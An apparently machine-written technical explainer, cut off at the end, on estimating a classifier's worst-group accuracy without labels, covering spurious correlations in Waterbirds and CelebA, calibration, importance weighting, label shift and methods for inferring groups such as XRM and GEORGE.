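# Estimating worst-group accuracy without labels from model confidence and agreement

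## The quantity to be estimated and the data at hand

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on a test set that people have already labeled with the right answers. High overall accuracy can hide a kind of input on which the classifier fails most of the time. Worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group in its data, reveals such failures. Measuring it directly requires labels for enough examples of every group, which developers often lack before deployment. Several methods try to estimate accuracy without those labels, using either the classifier's confidence or how often it agrees with other classifiers.

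Many of these hidden failures come from a spurious correlation, which is an association in the training data between the label and a feature of the input that does not determine the label. That feature is called the spurious attribute, or shortcut. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays of different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Such a network can do well only while the tokens and the disease occur together.

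### Two image datasets with a known shortcut

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, in which they controlled the shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other species). In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and about 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

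CelebA is a large collection of celebrity portraits in which the spurious correlation occurs naturally. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is the person's sex. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

*Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) lists the training counts for all four groups of each dataset. The Waterbirds test counts below come from *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), and the CelebA test counts come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

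| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
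| CelebA | woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Majority groups are those in which the spurious correlation holds, and minority groups are those in which it breaks. In Waterbirds, the majority groups are also the larger ones. In CelebA, however, the largest group is women without blond hair, which breaks the pairing of women with blond hair. Only 2.0% of the men are blond, so being male almost guarantees the label "not blond", whereas 24.2% of the women are blond, so being female is much less informative about hair color. The minority group that matters in CelebA is therefore blond men.

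In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class of birds evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure accuracy well. They could not do the same for CelebA, where the number of blond men is fixed by the collection. An accuracy near 50%, measured on that group's 180 test images, has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. The figure that researchers treat as the true accuracy when they check an estimate for this group is therefore uncertain by several points.

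### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Let f be the classifier, x an input, y its label and a the value of its spurious attribute. A group g consists of all examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups. The accuracy on a group is the probability that f is right about an example drawn from it:

acc(g) = P( f(x) = y, given that x belongs to g )

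With w(g) for the share of group g in the data, the two summary figures are

average accuracy = sum over all groups of w(g) × acc(g)

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups of acc(g)

Unlike average accuracy, worst-group accuracy does not depend on the group sizes. The average accuracy on a future population therefore cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, whatever its mixture of the groups, because a weighted average is never below its smallest term. This is guaranteed only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same, which it would not if the future population included waterbirds photographed in a desert.

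Later sections return to the following invented example. Suppose a developer has 10,000 source examples, meaning labelled examples from the distribution on which the model was trained, divided for simplicity into one majority and one minority group. The majority group has 9,500 examples, and the model errs on 190 of them, for an accuracy of 98%. The minority group has 500 examples, and the model errs on 200 of them, for an accuracy of 60%. The model makes 390 errors in total, so its average accuracy is 96.1%, and more than half of its errors fall in 5% of the data. The average would rise only to 98.1% if the model were right on every minority example, and fall only to 93.1% if it were wrong on every one. A developer who knows the average and the group sizes, but not how the errors are split between the groups, can conclude only that minority accuracy is between 22% (all 390 errors in the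 minority group) and 100% (none of them).

Real models behave similarly. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' networks reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group; on CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds averages weight each group by its share of the training set. The choice of weights matters, since weighting the two groups equally in the invented example would lower the average from 96.1% to 79%.

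Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, even among models trained on the same images. When Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on large weights in the network, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. Including their standard run, the averages lie within four points of each other, while the worst-group accuracies span more than fifty. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy has persisted since 2019. For standard training on Waterbirds, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 73.2% on the worst group against 90.8% on average, and for CelebA, 44.6% against 95.5%. Because worst-group accuracy varies this much between training runs, a developer has to estimate it for the model at hand rather than rely on a published figure.

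The estimate cannot come from the training images either. The standard networks of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified at least 99.9% of the worst group in the training set because they had in effect memorised it, but they did poorly on new examples from that group. Source data are useful only if the developer has kept them out of training.

Ye and colleagues note that the worst-performing groups are usually the minority ones, but Le and colleagues distinguish the worst group from the smallest because which group is worst depends on the model. In their CelebA experiments, an ordinary network did worst on blond men, the smallest group, with 50.2% accuracy. DCWP, a pruning method that removes connections from the network to weaken the shortcut, raised accuracy on blond men to 81.8%. The worst group was then women without blond hair, at 75.9%, so measuring only the smallest group would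 have overstated worst-group accuracy by about six points.

Worst-group accuracy also measures only one kind of failure. All members of a group share a label, so acc(g) is recall, such as the share of blond men whom the model recognises as blond. It doesn't measure precision, the share of people the model calls blond who really are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Change is Hard* that, across the models they trained on several datasets, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class.

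### The task, and what can be missing

The task is to estimate the share of target inputs that a fixed model classifies correctly, given labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A label-free estimator is a procedure that produces this estimate without target labels. It may use the source labels freely.

To estimate worst-group accuracy, the developer would run the estimator on each group separately and take the lowest result. Taking the lowest adds a small downward bias even if each group's estimate is right on average, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that noise has pushed down.

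If the source data include labelled minority examples, the developer can sometimes estimate accuracy on the minority group by counting the errors among them. In the invented example, 500 minority examples would be enough to estimate the 60% accuracy with a standard error of about 2.2 points, provided that someone knows which 500 they are and that the minority examples in the target resemble them. Often there are far fewer. Holstege and colleagues argue that a realistic validation set has the same skew as the training set. A Waterbirds validation set of 1,199 images with that skew would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy near 60% measured on 14 images has a standard error of 13 points.

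The task, by definition, provides no target labels. A separate question is how much can be inferred from the unlabelled inputs without them, and under what assumptions.

When groups are defined by both label and attribute, knowing an example's group means knowing its label. If a set of target photographs is known to show only waterbirds on land, for instance, the model's accuracy on that set is the fraction it classifies as waterbirds. Researchers who test an estimator on a single minority group therefore use the labels to select the group and then withhold them from the estimator. A developer without labels can at best sort by attribute, for instance by collecting every photograph with a land background, but that set mixes waterbirds with landbirds. Holstege and colleagues also allow groups to be defined by the attribute alone, which avoids this problem. For example, the hospital that took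 an X-ray is on record even if no one has read the image.

The attribute is often unknown too. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets, with the attribute known for both training and validation data, for validation data only, or for neither. They call the last condition the hardest and the most realistic. A developer who doesn't know the attribute can still split labelled source data by class, but this may hide poor accuracy on a small group. At the training proportions of Waterbirds, a model that correctly classified every waterbird on water but only about 60% of those on land would score 98.0% on waterbirds overall. Some methods try to infer the groups from the data instead.

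Finally, there may be no examples of the group at all. Le and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, including 5,526 in the training set, but none of the malignant cases did. To test on the missing group, they digitally added patches to pictures of malignant lesions, 821 of them in the test set. Yang and colleagues class such cases as "attribute generalization", and one of their 12 datasets has a group with no training examples. An estimator has no source examples of such a group to learn from, so it must rely on what it learned from the other groups. If the target data contain no examples either, the estimator cannot be run on that group.

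### Confidence, calibration and agreement

Most classifiers compute a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one, and predict the class with the largest. That largest probability is the model's confidence in its prediction:

conf(x) = maximum over all classes k of p(k, given x)

With two classes it lies between 0.5 and 1. Computing it takes no label, which is why estimators can use it on target data.

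A model is calibrated if, for every value of p, the predictions it makes with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, about 80 should be right. On data where the model is calibrated, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so accuracy could be estimated without labels by averaging the confidences. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by bin size.

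Calibration depends on both the model and the dataset, so a model can be calibrated on a whole dataset but miscalibrated on every part of it. Suppose the model in the invented example gave each of its 10,000 predictions a confidence of 0.961. It would be perfectly calibrated on the source data. It would be underconfident by 1.9 points on the majority group, which hardly matters, but overconfident by 36.1 points on the minority group.

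Agreement needs a second model. It is the fraction of inputs on which two models f and f′ predict the same class:

agreement = P( f(x) = f′(x) )

Measuring agreement between two models also requires no labels. But agreement differs from accuracy, since two models that both classify every waterbird on land as a landbird agree on all of those photographs and are wrong about every one.

### Estimating a number and ranking models

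The estimation error is the absolute difference between the estimated and the true accuracy, in percentage points. In the invented example, using the source average of 96.1% as the estimate for the minority group gives an error of 36.1 points. Researchers usually report the mean error over many models or many target sets, which can make an estimator look better than it is. An estimator that is off by one point on 19 target sets and by 36 on the twentieth has a mean error of under three points, even though the twentieth may be the minority group for which the estimate was needed. The absolute value also hides whether an estimate was too high or too low, and overestimates are usually more dangerous when deciding whether to deploy a model.

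Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy, and success at one does not imply success at the other. Suppose three models have true minority accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. An estimator that returns 85%, 90% and 95% ranks them correctly but has a mean error of 20 points. Another that returns 71%, 70% and 69% has a mean error of about seven points but reverses the order. A developer choosing among candidate models needs only the ranking, but deciding whether a model may be used at all requires the accuracy itself. For example, if no group's accuracy may fall below 80%, the first estimator's values would lead the developer to approve all three models, although only the third meets the requirement.

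On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose which version of a model to keep from a training run when no group labels are available. On average, the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class had a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, while the version with the highest overall accuracy was 15.0 points below. Worst-class accuracy worked well for choosing a version, but it can be a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy because it can be far higher, as the 98.0% for waterbirds shows.

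## What unlabelled data can and cannot settle

With unlimited labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, a developer would know exactly the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source, p_s(x, y), and the distribution of inputs in the target, p_t(x). The model's accuracy on the target may still be undetermined, because it also depends on p_t(y | x), the probability of each label for a given target input. Without target labels, only an assumption can connect that probability to the source.

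### The impossibility result

A quantity is identifiable if the known distributions and the developer's assumptions together allow only one value for it. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that, when nothing is assumed about the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable if and only if p_t(y given x), the target distribution of labels given inputs, is identifiable.

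For one direction of the proof, if only one p_t(y given x) is possible, the developer can compute the accuracy by averaging over the target inputs. For the other direction, suppose that two possible versions of it, P and Q, both fit everything the developer knows but differ on some inputs that occur in the target. With two classes, 0 and 1, one can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever P gives class 1 a higher probability than Q does, and 1 wherever P gives it a lower one. On each of these inputs an error is more likely under P than under Q, so the classifier's accuracy is lower under P. The developer has the same data in both cases, so no calculation on the data can give the correct accuracy for both.

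The result concerns classifiers in general. A particular model may have the same accuracy under P and Q if its extra errors on some inputs offset the errors it avoids on others, but the developer would have to show this for that model.

No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues accept that this includes their own estimator, average thresholded confidence, which counts confident predictions. They illustrate the point with two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs change, but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Under label shift, the frequencies of classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

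In their example the input is a single number, and each class follows a bell curve. Let the curves be centred at −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and let the source contain both classes equally. The target inputs follow a mixture of 10% of the first curve and 90% of the second. A model that always predicts class 1 has an error equal to the share of class 0 in the target. Under label shift that share is 10%. Under covariate shift it is 28%, because the curves overlap and every input keeps the probability of class 0 that it had in the balanced source. The same source data and target inputs therefore give an accuracy of 90% or 72%, depending on the type of shift.

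Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier. That is too strong, because a model that switches from class 0 to class 1 at zero errs 15.9% of the time under either assumption. The mistake comes from a sign error in their derivation. Their conclusion still holds, since it needs only one classifier whose errors differ.

The same limit applies to more cautious outputs such as prediction sets, which list several plausible labels instead of one. A developer may want the set to include the right label for, say, 90% of the examples in every class. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, constructed two targets with the same inputs and source. In the first, a class occurs only where the model rates it as plausible, while in the second it also occurs where the model rates it as implausible.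 A rule without target labels has to treat both targets alike, so if it covers the class in the second, its sets are needlessly large in the first. More unlabelled data would not help, since the developer already knows the inputs perfectly.

### When bird and background coincide

Suppose a shortcut is perfect in the source data, which contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Classifying by the bird and classifying by the background then both fit every source label. If the model has learned to use the background and the unlabelled target contains only photographs of waterbirds on land, the model will classify them all as landbirds. Its accuracy is 0% if the target labels follow the bird and 100% if they follow the background.

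The model's confidence on these photographs and its agreement with any other model are the same in either case, because both depend only on the inputs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that models can remain highly confident in their errors when a minority group dominates the target. A person's knowledge that the task is about birds comes from outside the data, and applying it to the photographs one by one amounts to labelling them.

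*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) tested a training method on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA altered so that the shortcut predicted every source label. The method finds rival rules using unlabelled target images, where the shortcut no longer reliably predicts the label, and then chooses between them using a few labelled target examples. The unlabelled images can show that the rules conflict, but not which one is right.

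The original Waterbirds training set is less ambiguous. The background matches the label in 95% of its images, but the remaining 240 show that the label depends on the bird. Whether those images are enough to estimate accuracy on the minority group depends on how the target is assumed to differ from the source.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

If covariate shift holds, the developer can estimate target accuracy by reweighting the source examples. Write [f(x) = y] for a quantity that is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

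target accuracy = sum over x and y of p_t(x) × p_t(y given x) × [f(x) = y]

Covariate shift allows p_s(y given x) to replace p_t(y given x). Multiplying and dividing by p_s(x) then gives

target accuracy = sum over x and y of p_s(x, y) × w(x) × [f(x) = y], with w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

This is an average over the source, so n labelled source examples yield the estimate

(1/n) × sum over i of w(x_i) × [f(x_i) = y_i]

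The procedure is called importance weighting. An input that is three times as common in the target as in the source counts three times. Every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source, because otherwise computing its weight would require dividing by zero. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that observed data cannot directly test the covariate-shift assumption.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative. A standard way to measure the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The table gives the effective sample size for the invented case of 10,000 source examples, 500 of them from the minority group, assuming only the proportions of the two groups change.

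| Minority share of target | Weight of a majority example | Weight of a minority example | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1 | 96.1% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 4 | 90.4% | 6,786 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 10 | 79.0% | 1,900 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 20 | 60.0% | 500 |

When the target is all minority, the 9,500 majority examples receive no weight, and the estimate is the accuracy on the 500 minority examples. The effective sample size cannot exceed 500, and it is smaller if the weights vary within the group. Importance weighting can find the relevant source examples when a developer does not know which they are, but it cannot add more. In a Waterbirds validation set with the skew of the training set, the estimate for waterbirds on land would depend on about 14 photographs. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*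 (2026) uses the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land as the unlabelled target and the other 4,739 images as the source, so the effective sample size for this group is zero.

### Weighting by user-supplied slices

The weights are hard to estimate for images, which have so many dimensions that almost no target image closely resembles a source image. An irrelevant change can also ruin the estimate. For example, if every target photograph came from a new camera that left a faint mark, no target input would occur in the source. In *Mandoline*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems by weighting on a few properties that the user considers relevant. The user writes "slicing functions", each of which returns yes or no for one property of an input, such as whether a photograph is blurry or a sentence contains "not".

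Mandoline splits the labelled source data in two. It fits weights on one half so that the pattern of slice answers matches the target's, allowing for correlations between slices and for any error rates the user supplies for them. It then computes the model's weighted accuracy on the other half. If the slices capture every relevant change without error, the estimate approaches the true accuracy as the data grow. Otherwise, a bias remains however much data there is. The random error shrinks as the source sample grows, but increases with the largest weight.

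Mandoline worked well when the user knew exactly what had changed. Chen and colleagues trained models to tell men from women in CelebA and raised the share of blurry images from 1% in the source to 30% in the target. With blurriness as the only slice, Mandoline's estimate of target accuracy for a ResNet-50 was off by 0.16 points, compared with 0.53 for weights estimated from the network's internal features and 1.74 for the unadjusted source accuracy. But the feature-based weights did better on a collection of online comments in which the share mentioning various identities had changed, with an error of 0.03 points compared with Mandoline's 0.12.

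When a model relies on a shortcut, slices that capture only the shortcut can make the accuracy estimate badly wrong. Suppose the target contains only waterbirds on land, and the user's one slice is "land background". At the training proportions of Waterbirds, the source has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land, and the slice gives them all the same weight. If the model is right about every landbird and 60% of the waterbirds, the estimate is 99.4%, almost 40 points too high. Covariate shift may well hold for whole photographs, since the bird is visible and determines the label. It fails badly given only the background, because waterbirds make up 1.6% of the land photographs in the source and 100% in the target.

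Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in practice in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often take a large overlap in words as a sign that it does. This shortcut works well in the SNLI dataset, where the second sentence fails to follow in only 1.7% of pairs with such overlap. In HANS, a test set built to expose the shortcut, every pair has the overlap, but the second sentence follows in only half of them. To make estimation feasible, Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the source data.

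A single slice for word overlap gave an error of 16.9 points. Adding slices for likely non-entailment, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced it to 5.9 points, and adding the output of a classifier trained to tell source from target reduced it to 0.6. That classifier perfectly picked out the HANS examples in the source, and weighting by its output alone gave an error of 1.2 points. The 0.6-point error thus depended on having labelled examples from the target distribution.

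### Label shift and changes in group proportions

Under label shift, the developer measures the model's accuracy on each class in the source and needs only the new class proportions. The model's own predictions reveal them. For waterbirds and landbirds, let v be the unknown share of waterbirds in the target:

share called waterbird = v × (share of waterbirds called waterbird) + (1 − v) × (share of landbirds called waterbird)

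The developer can get both rates on the right from the source data and the share on the left from the target data, and can then solve for v if the two rates differ.

A shortcut breaks the assumption, because the backgrounds change within each class. For example, a model might recognise 98% of the waterbirds in the source but only 60% of those on land, and mistake 1% of landbirds for waterbirds. On a target containing only waterbirds on land, it classifies 60% of the birds as waterbirds. The equation then gives a waterbird share of about 61% and an estimated accuracy of 98.4%, because the method counts nearly all the misclassified waterbirds as correctly classified landbirds.

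A weaker assumption fits the problem better. Under it, the proportions of the groups, each defined by label and background, may change in any way, but the distribution of photographs within each group stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied a case of this for demographic attributes, where, for example, the rate of a disease rises in one population but not in another. They proved that the model's error rate for each combination of attribute and label is then the same in the source and the target. If the attribute is recorded in the target, unlabelled data are enough to estimate the new label proportions within each population, and from these the average error.

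Under this assumption, estimating worst-group accuracy does not require unlabelled target data. As long as the same groups are present in source and target, worst-group accuracy is the same in both, so the developer can measure it on labelled source examples. Unlabelled data can improve the estimate of average accuracy, but they cannot make up for a shortage of labelled minority examples.

Unlabelled data become useful again if a group is missing from the source. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, removed all 1,832 waterbirds on water from the source and kept them in the target. Their aim was better predictions, but their assumptions also allow an estimate of accuracy on the missing group. They assume that the other groups keep their distributions and that the background of each target photograph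 is known. The target photographs on water are then a mixture of landbirds, familiar from the source, and the missing waterbirds. If v is the share of waterbirds among them and e the model's error rate on landbirds on water,

accuracy on the missing group = (share called waterbird − (1 − v) × e) / v

For example, if 40% of the target photographs on water show waterbirds (v = 40%), the model labels 31% of those photographs as waterbirds, and e is 5%, then the model's accuracy on the missing group is 70%. The result is sensitive to v, because the accuracy would be 79% if v were 35% and 63% if v were 45%.

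To determine v, Ying and colleagues require an "anchor set", a kind of photograph that sometimes occurs among landbirds on water but never among waterbirds on water. If 10% of the source photographs of landbirds on water are of this kind, but only 6% of all target photographs on water are, then landbirds must make up 60% of the target photographs on water.

The same reasoning could even settle the case in which bird and background coincide perfectly. If none of the target photographs on land are of a kind that only landbirds produce, they contain no landbirds, and the background model's accuracy is 0%. The assumption that landbirds on land look the same in the target as in the source rules out an accuracy of 100%. If the photographs showed landbirds in an unfamiliar forest, the method would wrongly count them as waterbirds.

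### Shifts that mix population change with data faults

The input changes discussed so far came from changes in the world, but inputs can also change because a computer system records them differently. If fewer chest X-rays show a hospital's metal token, the hospital may be sending fewer patients, or new software may be cropping the images. The share of patients with pneumonia may also change if the hospital is sending fewer patients, but cropping does not change it.

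Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, showed how much this distinction matters for a model that predicts which music-service customers will cancel. In one test, customers used the service less, which made cancellation more likely. In another, a faulty link between data tables set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, although their behaviour had not changed. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. They used importance weighting and also optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a labelled old one and assumes the label is the same. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

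| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only for the change that it assumes. When both changes occurred, both methods did worse than making no adjustment.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately on old, labelled data. They use logs from the data system to find, for instance, how many table links failed, and introduce the same failures into the old records. They then weight these records to match the current population, using only features that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compute its weighted performance.

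Across twelve tabular datasets with missing values added artificially, the combined method estimated accuracy with a mean error of 1.7 points, against 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for no adjustment. For the F1 score of a model predicting loan defaults, however, making no adjustment gave a smaller error than the combined method, 2.9 points against 3.4. These figures are for whole batches of data, so they do not show how well the method would do on a minority group.

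The main experiments also assumed that engineers had identified every fault. With four faults at once, the error grew as more of them went unnoticed. The method can also miss population changes, because the weighting assumes that customers who match on the unaffected features behave as they did before. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 that the added faults had not caused. The share of customers cancelling had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

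## Deciding which groups to estimate for

A developer cannot find the photographs of waterbirds on land in unlabelled target data without knowing which birds are waterbirds, and sorting by background alone mixes waterbirds with landbirds. This difficulty is easy to miss in benchmarks, where researchers already have the labels.

Using the model's prediction in place of the missing label makes the problem worse. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds that correctly classified 57.3% of the waterbirds on land in the test set. At that rate, the network would misclassify about 24 of 56 such birds as landbirds, and sorting by prediction would put those 24 in the landbird group. Its accuracy measured against the predicted labels would be 100%, because every prediction would match itself.

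Labelled source data are easier to sort into groups, because only the attribute is missing. Most methods for recovering it come from research on retraining, which trains a second model with more weight on minority examples so that it relies less on the shortcut. Researchers judge these methods mainly by the retrained model's worst-group accuracy. A grouping that works well for retraining can still mix the groups too much for measuring accuracy.

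### Predicting the attribute from a few annotations

In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) start with data in which every image has a class label and a small fraction also have the attribute labeled. They train a separate network to predict the attribute, first from the annotated images and then also from its own confident predictions on some of the unannotated ones. The network then predicts the attribute of images it did not train on, and each image's group is the combination of this prediction and its known class label.

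The network becomes confident about common groups sooner, so with a single confidence threshold, most of its training data would come from those groups. In CelebA, 712 of the roughly 105,000 images that passed such a threshold, or 0.68%, showed blond men. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups contribute similar numbers of images, which raised the share of blond men to 29.5%.

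With annotations for 10% of the CelebA validation set, including 18 blond men, the network recognised 83.6% of blond men as men. With annotations for 5%, including 8 blond men, it recognised 75.7%. These figures are recall, the share of the true group that the method recovers. Measuring a group's accuracy also requires high precision, meaning that most of the examples assigned to the group belong to it.

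High precision is hard to achieve for a rare group. In the 10% run, the network mistook only 4.9% of blond women for men, but CelebA's training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. At these rates, the inferred group of "blond men" would contain about 1,160 men and 1,120 women. If a hair-colour model were right about 45% of the blond men and 90% of the blond women, its accuracy on the inferred group would be about 67%, which is 22 points higher than its accuracy on the actual blond men.

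Retraining still works despite such mixing. With the same 10% of annotations, Nam and colleagues' retrained model reached 90.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88.5% when they used the true attribute for every training image.

A developer who knew how often the attribute network errs could correct for the mixing if its mistakes were independent of those of the model under test. That independence is doubtful for CelebA. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, found that their attribute classifier tended to mistake women with short hair for men. A hair-colour model that uses short hair as a sign of "not blond" would misclassify some of the same women.

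### Inferring groups from a model's behaviour

Han and Zou's classifier needs no attribute annotations. Their method, GIC, requires a second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions, and it relies on the fact that a spurious correlation changes from one dataset to another. GIC trains a classifier to minimise

(error in predicting the training labels) − γ × (difference between the datasets in how its output relates to the label)

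where γ sets the weight of the second term. Both the bird and the background help to predict the training labels. Only the background's relation to the label differs between the datasets, so the second term favours a classifier that detects the background.

If the second dataset has no labels, GIC compares image features instead, but these can also differ between the datasets for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as a new camera. Han and Zou recovered more than 60% of the minority examples on four datasets, and more than 80% on three of them, including CelebA.

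*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that infers groups using only the labelled training set. XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of that set, and deliberately makes both rely on the shortcut. During training, each example's label may change to the class predicted by the network that does not train on that example. With two classes, a prediction made with confidence p replaces the label with probability 2p − 1, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.8 at p = 0.9. Confident mistakes on unseen examples often come from the shortcut, so training on them makes the networks rely on it more. After training, XRM assigns an example to the inferred minority if either network misclassifies it.

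These groups worked as well as human annotations for retraining on Waterbirds, giving a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 86.5% for the annotations. They are unsuitable for evaluation because XRM chooses the inferred minority using its two networks' errors. Both networks are right about every example outside that minority. On Waterbirds they mostly agreed, so each network's accuracy on the minority would be close to zero. A different model would do better there, but the group would still over-represent photographs that are hard for similar networks.

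XRM also assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption with coloured digits, using two tasks whose pooled training data were indistinguishable. Retraining on XRM's groups raised test accuracy from 37% to 71% when the digit's shape was the reliable feature, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was. The training data did not determine which feature to treat as the shortcut, as was also the case when bird and background coincided perfectly.

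Kumar's signal is how easily a prediction changes. A fully trained network classifies most majority examples by a shared rule, such as one based on the background, but has to memorise many minority examples individually. Kumar expected memorised predictions to change more easily, and tested this by blurring each Waterbirds training image and checking whether the predicted class changed.

| Group | Training images | Share whose prediction changed |
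|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |

The test found 70.4% of the minority images, but only 36.6% of the images it flagged were from a minority group, because the majority is large enough that wrongly flagging a small share of it adds many images. Kumar reports a single training run on this dataset. Checking for a changed prediction requires no labels, so a developer could run the test on target photographs. However, the network has not memorised those photographs, so the explanation for the signal may not apply to them.

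### Discovering groups by clustering

Clustering methods look for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly, without requiring an attribute to be chosen in advance. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced one called GEORGE, which clusters the images of each class separately, using the internal features that a trained network computes for each image. The lowest cluster accuracy then serves as an estimate of worst-group accuracy.

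Sohoni and colleagues compared this estimate with the true value on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of handwritten digits. The digit task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with most of the eights removed from the data. For CelebA, they also clustered features from BiT, a network trained on a much larger image collection.

| Data and features | Overall accuracy | Lowest cluster accuracy | True worst-group accuracy |
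|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| CelebA, BiT features | 95.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

The clusters are a much better guide to worst-group accuracy than overall accuracy is, but on Waterbirds and CelebA the standard version overestimates it by 13 to 16 points, probably because the clusters mix groups. In Waterbirds, one cluster contained about 91% of the training set's waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 19% of that cluster. With BiT features, blond men made up 93% of the best-matching CelebA cluster, and the estimate was about six points too low.

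A developer would not have known to prefer BiT. GEORGE chooses between clusterings by how well separated the clusters are, and on CelebA, BiT's clusters were less well separated than those from the ordinary features. On the other datasets, BiT's features produced worse groups.

The estimate for the digits was too low for a more useful reason. GEORGE often found a small cluster of sevens written with a crossbar, on which accuracy was below 90%. Nobody had listed these sevens as a group, so the true worst-group accuracy did not count them separately. On photographs of skin lesions, Sohoni and colleagues found a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network was worse at telling these lesions from malignant ones than it was with benign lesions in general.

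Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested such methods on a larger scale in *Domino*. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, each with a model and a known group on which the model did badly. Their own method, Domino, represents inputs with a network trained on pairs of inputs and text. It clusters inputs that are similar in content, true label and predicted label, then picks the phrase that best describes each cluster.

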